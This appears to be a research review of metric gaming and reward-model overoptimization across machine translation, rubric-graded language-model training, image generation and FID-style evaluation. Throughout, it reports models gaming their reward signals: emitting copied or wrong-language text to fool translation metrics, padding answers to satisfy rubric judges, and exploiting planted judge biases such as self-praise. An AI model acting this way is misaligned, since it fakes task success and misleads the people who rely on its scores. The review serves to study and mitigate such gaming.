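Translations can improve substantially even when their metric score is inflated. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations per sentence and kept the one with the highest CometKiwi score. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments for each model size. The mean rating rose from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model (3 billion parameters) and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest (72 billion), about level with the human reference at 73.5.

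Small models with 1,024 candidates scored lower on BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF, than larger models with one candidate, but the annotators mostly rated the small models higher. A drop in word overlap alone is therefore weak evidence of gaming.

The same procedure failed for English to Icelandic, which the models translate poorly. In one example, the chosen translation scored 0.30 with a single candidate and was garbled Icelandic. With 1,024 candidates, it scored 0.80 and was almost entirely Chinese. Scores from the other neural metrics, which were not used for selection, also rose steadily with the number of candidates. The fall in chrF++ was justified this time, because the Icelandic words were gone. The candidates for Japanese included good translations that CometKiwi could select, but the highest-scoring candidates for Icelandic exploited its failure to penalize text in the wrong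 language.

### Embedding similarity as a training reward

Since 2025, developers have used many of these metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. *R1-T1* (2025) rewards a translation model with COMET, and *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore as one of four rewards for a character's lines.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, report gains from a simple cosine reward. They taught a Chinese-capable language model Tibetan by sampling eight outputs per prompt and favouring those whose sentence embeddings were closest to the reference's. The reward was zero for a similarity $s$ below a threshold $\tau$ and $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ above it. Their encoder is multilingual, so text that mixed languages could also have scored well,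 and they therefore added a separate reward for writing only in the right script.

After learning to translate, the model scored 5.15 points higher on a Chinese reading test than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning on reference texts, so it had forgotten less. Its win rate for Tibetan headlines was also 16.1% higher, although its wording overlapped less with the references. Language models judged the headlines, and no human confirmed that they were better.

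BERTScore was less useful in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to reconstruct a text from another language model's internal activations. The researchers trained the model on 18,295 pairs of reconstructions, each ranked by BERTScore. BERTScore hardly changed, and measures of whether the reconstructions kept the gist and the details fell slightly. Rewards based on questions about the text improved both measures substantially while BERTScore went down. The BERTScore reward gave little guidance about what mattered, but the model didn't game it, since the score never rose.

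Regression metrics give a stronger signal, and models have found several ways to exploit it:

- **Copying the source.** In *TAPO* (2026), a model trained on xCOMET quickly learned to repeat the foreign source text word for word, which often earned a high score.
- **Writing in the wrong language.** In *Mending the Holes* (2026), a model trained only on a quality-estimation metric gave 92.43% of its translations in the wrong language. Other failures included paraphrasing the source and leaving out or adding content.
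- **Vague paraphrase.** In *Translation with Thought* (2026), training only on COMET-type metrics kept the reward high while BLEU fell rapidly.

*TAPO* found CometKiwi more robust than xCOMET, but the Icelandic example shows that this doesn't always hold. The remedies resemble those of 2023. *Mending the Holes* adds a reward for aligning the words of the source and the translation. *Translation with Thought* adds BLEU, and both kinds of score then improved together.

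Tan and colleagues reproduced a similar method, MT-Zero-R1, for English to Chinese. With a larger version of CometKiwi as the only reward, a 3-billion-parameter model scored lower than an off-the-shelf model of the same size and family on both BLEU (22.9 against 30.4) and xCOMET (69.8 against 70.9). Adding BLEU to the reward raised the scores to 34.3 BLEU and 72.0 xCOMET. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the CometKiwi reward alone again had a much lower BLEU (27.8 against 35.2) but a higher xCOMET (78.0 against 73.6). The higher xCOMET could reflect a real improvement with freer wording or an error that xCOMET shares with CometKiwi, and only human ratings could show which.

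## Fixed judge networks and reward models

COMET and BLEURT learn from human ratings but still compare a translation with a reference. A judge network grades an answer to a request, or picks the better of two answers, without needing a reference. That makes it useful for essays, medical advice and other requests with no single correct answer. Developers use judges both to evaluate systems and to train them.

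### A learned opinion

An embedding distance measures how far an output is from given data, whereas a judge's grade predicts what people would think of the output. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and training then adjusts its features to predict past ratings, while Inception-v3's features were never adjusted for grading. The reward model becomes sensitive to any trait that distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones in those ratings.

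Most reward models give each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until this formula predicts the raters' choices between pairs of answers as well as possible:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, people should prefer A 73% of the time, and with a 2-point lead, 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the scale has no fixed zero and no maximum. FID can't fall below 0, but a reward can keep rising long after the answers have stopped improving.

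General-purpose language models used as judges follow written instructions or a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer). Some judges give high grades to outputs with no content.

### A gold model in place of people

Measuring how quality changes as a developer optimizes a reward takes a very large number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores defined answer quality in the experiment. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

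The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-$n$ selection generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that answers with high proxy scores become more likely.

As a measure of how far the optimized system $\pi$ had moved from the original $\pi_0$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

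The KL divergence from the original system is the average, over the optimized system's answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. If every answer it gives is 55 times as likely as before, the divergence is log 55, or about 4. If an answer beats a share $u$ of the original system's answers, best-of-$n$ selection multiplies its probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

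With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the initial gain, and $\beta$ sets how fast further optimization erodes it. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. The team chose the first curve using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and the curve correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

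With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1$. The divergence there is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. The gold score falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000, although the proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising on average.

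Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers that lie outside the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. As in the earlier COMET example, independent bell-shaped errors inflate the proxy score, but a fixed share of each gain is real, so the gold score would rise more slowly without declining.

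One prompt in their experiments was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 candidate answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a statement about tornadoes highest. The proxy score of the top answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. So the gold model also makes mistakes, and the curves measure only how far the proxy departs from it.

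Larger proxies withstood more optimization, while the size of the language model being optimized mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning required far more divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for the same gain, so divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

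### How much optimization the ratings can support

Direct preference methods, which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve fits their results, with GPT-4's choices as the gold standard. A curve with $d^2$ in place of $d \log d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

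Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and a share $p$ of those is relevant to a given request. The system can therefore choose among about $2pM$ answers that the ratings say anything about. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ random answers lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average when $m$ is large. Allowing a divergence of at most $K$ imposes a similar limit, so the gain in true quality is at most

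$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

A developer should therefore let $K$ grow roughly like $\log(pM)$. A smaller allowance wastes information in the ratings, and a larger one invites overoptimization.

They tested the dependence on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, $M$ ranged from 600 to 300,000, and selection used up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, and the difference between it and $\sqrt{\log M}$ was statistically significant only for the larger proxies. Under both logarithmic fits, the peak score improves slowly with more data. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going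 from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%.

### Language models that grade by rubric

Recent work has moved from reward models to language models that grade by rubric. The language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models from different companies checked the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three checkers rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and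 28% with GPT-OSS-120B.

The same split appeared on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the better judge was still improving at the end. In a typical error, the judge credited an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or only mentioned the criterion's topic.

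Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini again supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the outputs as a check. On HealthBench's hardest questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the check score reached 31.2%. The check score then declined while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the check score fell 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. Greater strictness would explain why Claude gave lower scores throughout, but not why its scores fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

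Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to see how a model finds any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, and recorded the score without the bonus separately. The table covers their runs on instruction following. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. A value above 1 means it was more common in successful ones.

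| Feature that earned the bonus | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| No bonus | – | – | 33.3 |

The model found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. All three models that exploited a bias ended up scoring below 31.7, the model's score before any training. A model can also finish a training run without finding a bias in the judge. The model did not exploit a fourth bonus, for phrases of blessing, or one of the four bonuses in a parallel set of runs on health questions.

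A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had their three checkers compare it with the untrained model. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which put about 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain. An answer can earn those points by getting longer, and little penalizes the false claims it adds.

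People did not settle which verdict was right. But language-model judges tend to favor long answers, so it is hard to attribute their preference for the shorter answers to judge bias.

### Image generators tuned to preferences

The Human Preference Score (HPS) is a reward model for image generators, made by further training CLIP on people's choices between images. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro-1B on HPS, on an object detector that checks for the requested items, and on a judge of whether the image matches the prompt. Each reward improved its own kind of score and harmed others. HPS led to oversaturated images that followed the prompt less well, and the detector led to simple scenes of lower visual quality.

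Duplicated limbs, bent rackets and merged bodies appeared whichever reward was used for training. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images, each with one that people had marked as clean and one marked as flawed. Eight existing reward models were poor at telling them apart, favoring the clean image in only 39% to 68% of the pairs, counting ties as half. HPS favored it in 53%. Training on HPS still raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark from 0.355 to 0.452.

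Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, worked with much stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. They used a public reward model, PickScore, and one of their own, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where people compare the outputs of anonymous AI models. When they trained FLUX.2-dev on either reward model alone, the reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined.

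The table gives the share of comparisons in which Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator to the original. A checklist tests whether the image contains what the prompt specifies. "Limits" penalize unrequested additions when the prompt requires strict adherence.

| Reward | FLUX.2-dev, Arena model | FLUX.2-dev, PickScore | Ideogram 4, Arena model | Ideogram 4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
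| Preference alone | 50.7% | 46.1% | 26.6% | 33.4% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% | 40.1% | 52.4% |
| Preference, checklist and limits | 64.2% | 58.1% | 55.3% | 53.7% |

All the Ideogram runs also included a reward for legible text, because training had damaged the generator's lettering. For FLUX.2-dev, each number comes from the best of five checkpoints, chosen with the same judge, which biases the results upward. Even so, training on preference alone at best tied with the original generator.

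Visitors to Arena then compared the finished generators blind. The final FLUX.2-dev, which combined several versions, gained 69 points on the site's rating scale, a gap at which the higher-rated model should win about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, but its new score had an uncertainty of 13, so its improvement is less certain. Preference training can thus produce gains that people notice, but people did not vote on the versions trained on preference alone, so the evidence that those versions failed comes from evaluations by other models.

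FLUX.2-dev won more comparisons when the reward model was trained on more votes, roughly as Aouad and colleagues would predict. With the full set of rewards, its win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full collection of more than 5 million.

### Judges that favor their relatives

Judge models can create a problem similar to that of shared encoders. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a large model, then use the same large model, or a closely related one, to grade the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that such judges tend to favor their own students.

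Each student was trained on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and the same three models then judged the students in pairs. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that judge's and a rival judge's win rates for the same student. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the rival, the average is 50% and the excess is 10 points, giving a score of 20%. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

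| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The large scores all came from pairs of judges that included Gemini. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the score was only −0.1% for one kind of student and 1.7% for another. Part of the effect may therefore reflect how much two judges' preferences differ to begin with. This part of the study had no human ratings, so the score can't establish which judge is right.

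Leakage doesn't require the judges to recognize their students. When asked to identify them, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse, although a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three groups of students apart 82.4% of the time. The judges seem to respond to the style of the answers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming.

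A judge shows self-preference, the more direct case, when it favors its own answers. A version of GPT-4 judges the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard and ranks one place higher there than in Arena's human votes. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues treat as GPT-4's students, rank 1.33 places higher on average. With so few models, this is only a hint that leakage can matter as much as self-preference.

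Rewording the judge's instructions did not reduce the bias. Correcting its scores with a separate set of examples cut the difference between errors in favor of GPT-4's students and errors against them from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points.

### What reduces overoptimization

A second judge helps if it detects flaws that the first one misses. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector and still got oversaturated images, because neither penalized them. They did better with a new judge built from about 200 examples of clean and flawed images, which chose the clean image in 80% of the test pairs. Judges of the same type may offer less protection. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the kinds of error were nearly the same.

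Results also depend on how the scores enter the reward. Ban and colleagues built detectors for two faults that had appeared in training, garbled lettering and unwanted photorealism. The generator trained with the Arena model won 52.6% of comparisons with the original when avoiding a fault earned extra reward, and 63.5% when a fault instead cancelled any positive preference reward. A bonus gives the generator another score to exploit, whereas cancelling the preference reward can't raise the total.

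Some methods change the judge during training. AdvFD does this for Fréchet distances by training one of its encoders alongside the generator. For reward models, the usual method is to collect new ratings of the current system's answers and retrain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 3$, four rounds would add about 2.1. The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

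Yang, Guo and colleagues found a cheaper variant that keeps the judge but ignores a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's check score was up to 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science than with ordinary training. Peak scores hardly changed. The ordinary medical run had reached 31.2% at step 240, while the best run with ignored criteria averaged 30.1% late in training. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have worked at least as well, but the developer would have needed to know when the peak occurred.

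Developers often penalize a model for moving away from the starting model by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence between the two from the reward. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

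A penalty or a stopping rule still needs a threshold, and the training reward doesn't provide one. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three checkers' score. This signal can show that a model has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

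A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem with a known result or a piece of code with tests, so the reward need not depend on a judge network's score. Most requests can be checked only in part, though, and optimization then shifts to the parts the program can't check. In Hong and colleagues' work, a detector checked that the requested objects were present, and the generator learned to draw them in plain, less realistic scenes.

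## Checking a gain with graders that were not optimized

A developer who has improved one score can check whether the gain also appears in scores from other graders. The useful graders for this are held-out ones, which were not used to train the system, choose among its versions or select its outputs. For FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend at least one such check, a Fréchet distance computed with an encoder that was not trained to classify ImageNet.

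### How much of a gain carries over

Dividing one gain by the other gives a simple measure:

$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{\text{percentage improvement under the held-out grader}}{\text{percentage improvement under the optimized grader}}$$

Carry-over is 1 if both scores improve by the same percentage, 0 if the held-out score stays the same, and negative if it gets worse. This is not an established measure, and the values below were calculated for this report from published tables. It suits distances, which have a true zero. Reward model scores have no fixed zero, so percentage changes in them mean little.

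When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected finished portraits to suit Inception-v3, FID fell by 66.4% and the CLIP distance by 4.3%, a carry-over of 0.06. Training produces a wider range of carry-over values. The table shows how the six ratios behind FDr6 changed when Yang and colleagues trained the small generator pMF-B on different encoders. A minus sign means an improvement.

| Encoders in the loss | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP | Carry-over to CLIP |
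|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | −76% | −35% | −26% | −38% | −16% | −10% | 0.13 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | −51% | −82% | −51% | −46% | −44% | −16% | 0.19 |
| DINOv2 | +47% | +11% | −79% | −21% | −45% | −32% | 0.40 |
| MAE | +93% | −1% | −48% | −92% | −53% | −43% | 0.47 |
| SigLIP2 | +132% | +39% | −58% | −34% | −88% | −53% | 0.61 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | −72% | −56% | −54% | −83% | −78% | −58% | 0.81 |

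Training on Inception alone improved the Inception ratio by 75.8% and the CLIP ratio by 9.6%. With three encoders in the loss, the improvements were 71.7% and 57.9%. Carry-over to CLIP thus rose from 0.13 to 0.81, although the gain on Inception was slightly smaller. (The 0.81 uses Inception's improvement as the divisor. With the average improvement of all three trained encoders, it would be 0.75.)

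SigLIP2 and CLIP both learned from captions, but that can explain only a small part of the better result. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-v2 did not learn from captions, and their ratios still improved by 54% and 56%. Training on MAE alone also improved the CLIP ratio by 43%, even though MAE only learned to reconstruct images.

The Inception column shows the risk of trusting a single held-out grader. If Inception-v3 were the only check, training on DINOv2, MAE or SigLIP2 would look like a failure, even though it produced images with better-structured objects than training on Inception did. When two graders disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong.

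One way to estimate a normal carry-over is to measure it for an improvement that didn't come from optimizing a grader, such as making the generator larger. Yang and colleagues publish the ratios for two sizes of several generators. Going from the smaller to the larger gives a carry-over from Inception to CLIP of 0.90 for JiT, 0.91 for MAR, 1.15 for BAR and 1.62 for pMF. By that standard, 0.13 is very low and 0.81 is only a little low. The comparison is rough because developers may have tuned each size for FID.

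The baseline should be the best available alternative, because almost any generator looks good beside one that failed. Van Assel and colleagues trained a generator with an imitation of Inception-v3, and its FID and CLIP distance were much better than those of their failed generator, which had no encoder. Its carry-over against that baseline is 0.62. Compared with the generator whose encoder filled in images with 75% hidden, its FID was 27% better but its CLIP distance was three times as large, which gives a carry-over of −7.6.

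An early gain can also hide later gaming. In the JiT-B run by Gao and colleagues, the carry-over to CLIP was −0.29 between 50,000 and 75,000 steps. The carry-over for the whole run could still be positive if the CLIP distance had improved enough at the start, so it is better to compute it separately for successive stretches of training.

Even a high carry-over doesn't prove that quality improved. Suppose the gain under the optimized grader consists of a real improvement $q$, an error $s$ that the held-out grader shares, and an error $u$ that it doesn't. If the held-out grader registers all of $q$, then

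$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{q+s}{q+s+u} \;\ge\; \frac{q}{q+s+u}.$$

If a 60% gain consists of 20 points of real improvement, 10 of shared error and 30 of unshared error, carry-over is 0.5, but only a third of the gain is real. A held-out grader that registers only part of $q$ causes the opposite error, making real gains look like gaming.

### What an average can hide

FDr6 has become a common check, but many of the generators now scored with it were trained on some of its encoders. JiT-B, trained on three of them, has an FDr6 of 5.53. Its average is 8.45 on the three encoders it wasn't trained on, which implies an average of 2.61 on the three it was. JiT-H is a more extreme case, with an average ratio of 0.85 on the encoders it was trained on, which puts its images closer to the training set than real photographs are. Its average on the other encoders is 4.44, and FDr6 averages the two to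 2.65.

Averaging over all six encoders can reverse the ranking given by the unused ones. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* compares several methods, including AMFD, that train on the same three encoders. On pMF-H, a version of AMFD has a slightly worse FDr6 than FD-loss (1.93 against 1.89) but a better average over the unused encoders (2.43 against 2.69).

The paper's own method, MGFlow, models the features with several Gaussians instead of one. Its best version minimizes a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of a Fréchet distance, so training differs from the evaluation in both its scoring rule and three of the encoders. On pMF-H, it lowers FDr6 from FD-loss's 1.89 to 1.45, and about nine tenths of that improvement comes from the encoders not used in training. FID worsens from 0.77 to 1.07, so a developer who looked only at FID would have rejected the method.

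*Align the Pair, Not the Sample* reports its main average with and without the encoder used in training. Its method, RePrime, pulls a one-step generator's internal features towards those of DINOv2, which is also one of the five encoders in that average. The average improved by 9.4% for the small generator and 13.3% for the large one. Without DINOv2, the gains were 8.6% and 12.7%, so including DINOv2 in the average accounts for little of the improvement. However, the CLIP distance did not improve for the small generator.

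Another result in the same paper shows why the average is still worth reporting. A variant of RePrime trained in a single stage had an FID of 2.47. Training it for another 25,000 updates to match features from ConvNeXt and a version of MAE halved its FID to 1.22 but worsened the five-encoder average from 9.75 to 10.60. The researchers interpret this as a trade of semantic quality for fidelity. Because Inception-v3, which FID uses, is one of the five encoders, the other four must have worsened by about 11% on average.

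A report that averages over unused encoders also has to give the ratio for each one. For JiT-H after FD-loss, the three unused ratios are 0.86, 2.10 and 10.37. The last, from CLIP, makes up nearly four fifths of their sum, so a method that improved only the CLIP ratio could appear to generalize broadly.

### How independent the held-out grader is

In the portrait experiment and its four counterparts with other images, the result of the check depended heavily on which network was used. The carry-over from selection for Inception-v3 was 0.41 to 0.66 for ResNet-50, 0.14 to 0.23 for SwAV, and 0.06 to 0.17 for CLIP. For portraits, the distance measured with ResNet-50 fell by 37%. SwAV learned from the same photographs as ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 but without their labels, so shared labels seem to increase carry-over much more than shared images do.

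Encoders can also be related through their design. Van Assel and colleagues moved their DINOv2 results from the main comparison to an appendix because one of their training encoders imitated DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Their independent grader was CLIP, which had no role in training any of their encoders.

The linear test measures how well one encoder's features predict another's. The imitator of Inception-v3 predicted 46% of the variance in Inception's features, while the imitator of DINOv3 predicted only 20% of the variance in DINOv3's. DINOv3's features may be harder to predict, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that its imitator was a worse copy. The test can therefore rank training encoders by their closeness to one grader, but not graders by their independence from one training encoder.

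Independence alone does not make a grader useful either. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues list an untrained network, alongside CLIP and SwAV, as a possible alternative to Inception-v3. An untrained network has learned nothing that a training encoder could share, but its measures of image similarity also match human judgments poorly.

A held-out encoder therefore needs a record of agreement with people. In a large 2023 study of how realistic people found generated images, George Stein and colleagues found that FID did not reflect people's judgments of diffusion models, and they recommended DINOv2 for Fréchet distances. In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues matched the raters' ranking of the two Muse versions with CMMD, but that metric combines CLIP features with a Gaussian-kernel MMD, so its success can't be credited to CLIP alone. The more recent correlations from Ristori and colleagues favored DINOv2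 on ImageNet but put Inception-v3 slightly ahead on faces, so an encoder's record on one kind of image may not carry over to another.

Encoders recommended as graders because their features match human judgement are also good to train with, and developers now use DINOv2 in REPA, RAE and RePrime. As a result, the encoders with the best record as graders are often the first to stop being independent of the models they grade.

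### Making encoders comparable

*HistoFID* measured how much the raw Fréchet distance depends on the encoder, using microscope images of breast tissue. It split images from one archive into two groups of 25,000 and computed the distance between them with six encoders, five of them trained on tissue images. The distance between the same two groups ranged from 5.9 to 175.2, depending on the encoder. The number of features did not explain which encoders gave larger distances.

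The paper corrects for this by dividing each distance by the real-against-real distance, which it calls the encoder's floor. It measures the remaining disagreement with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across encoders divided by the mean. For two sets from the same archive, the coefficient fell from 1.19 to 0.13, but this was almost guaranteed because the distance and the floor then measure nearly the same thing. In a better test, which compared the archive with a public collection, it fell from 0.99 to 0.42. Subtracting the floor instead of dividing by it removed only 2% to 3% of the variation.

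The remaining disagreement split the encoders into two groups. With three of them, including Inception-v3, the public collection measured 16 to 17 times the floor. With the other three, all large and trained mostly on private hospital images, it measured 7 to 8 times. The paper suggests that the second group is less sensitive to differences between laboratories, which is useful for diagnosis but a drawback when the goal is to detect those differences.

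The choice of encoder also affected which of two tissue generators scored better. PixCell beat CytoSyn under Inception-v3 (1.96 against 2.14, lower is better), but CytoSyn beat PixCell under the other five encoders. The smallest of those five gaps was close to zero, and the largest was 1.42 for CytoSyn against 2.52 for PixCell. CytoSyn scored better even under UNI2-h, which might have favored PixCell because PixCell takes feature vectors from UNI2-h's predecessor, UNI, as input. CytoSyn received no such input, so the two generators did not work under equal conditions.

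Two pathologists then ranked altered images by their similarity to an original, without knowing how each had been altered. Their rankings correlated at 0.95 or 0.96 with those of all three encoders tested, including Inception-v3. Such uniform agreement suggests that the test was too easy to separate the encoders. It used changes in staining, focus and compression, whereas the encoders had disagreed about generators. (The lead researchers work for a company whose compression software the paper also evaluates, though that has little bearing on the comparison of encoders.)

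The paper advises reporting the calibrated distance under more than one encoder, together with recall. Calibration puts encoders on a similar scale, but it can't make a dependent encoder independent.

### What an audit would contain

No standard audit exists, but researchers have proposed or used most of the parts.

An audit would begin with disclosure. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj asked in 2020 that researchers label generators trained on FID, and the same reasoning applies to every pretrained network that influenced a system. RePrime, for example, uses DINOv2 to guide internal features, ConvNeXt and a version of MAE to match distributions, and ConvNeXt again, along with a learned perceptual distance, to reconstruct images. A network also influences a system when its scores are used to choose settings. Even in the human study by Yang and colleagues, every generator ran with the settings that gave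 it the best FID. Van Assel and colleagues chose one guidance setting per generator and reported all their scores at that setting, which at least kept them from picking the best setting for each score separately.

Gao and colleagues and the MGFlow paper report a separate average over the three encoders left out of the loss. When MGFlow trained on Inception-v3 alone, the paper reported the average over the other five. Checking those five changed which version looked best. A mixture of 16 Gaussians had the best FID (1.46), while a combination of 1, 4 and 16 had a slightly worse FID (1.51) but the best average over the five unused encoders (13.08 against 13.41).

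Developers should choose these graders before training so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards. For the generator trained on Inception alone, carry-over was 0.13 to CLIP but 0.51 to MAE, so the same gain could look mostly spurious under CLIP or half real under MAE. In machine translation, the correction for metric interference avoids relying on one grader by predicting the inflated score from several other metrics.

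Repeated runs show whether a difference is larger than chance variation. *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* trained its small generators twice with each recipe. Runs of the same recipe differed by at most 0.21 in FDr6, while the recipes differed from each other by 0.9 to 1.2. For the large generator, the FID gain of 0.019 was within the variation between random seeds, but the gain in the five-encoder average was not.

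A stress test examines the grader instead of the system. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this by selecting images to lower FID, Gao and colleagues by learning a noise pattern, and Yang and colleagues by training at an extreme learning rate. *HistoFID* tested its encoders more gently, applying 25 kinds of change to 1,000 images. It scaled each encoder's results so that the least disruptive change scored 0 and the most disruptive scored 1. A strong blur scored 0.42 with Inception-v3 but only 0.03 with two of the tissue encoders, so a developer who grades with either of those two has particular reason to check for blurry output.

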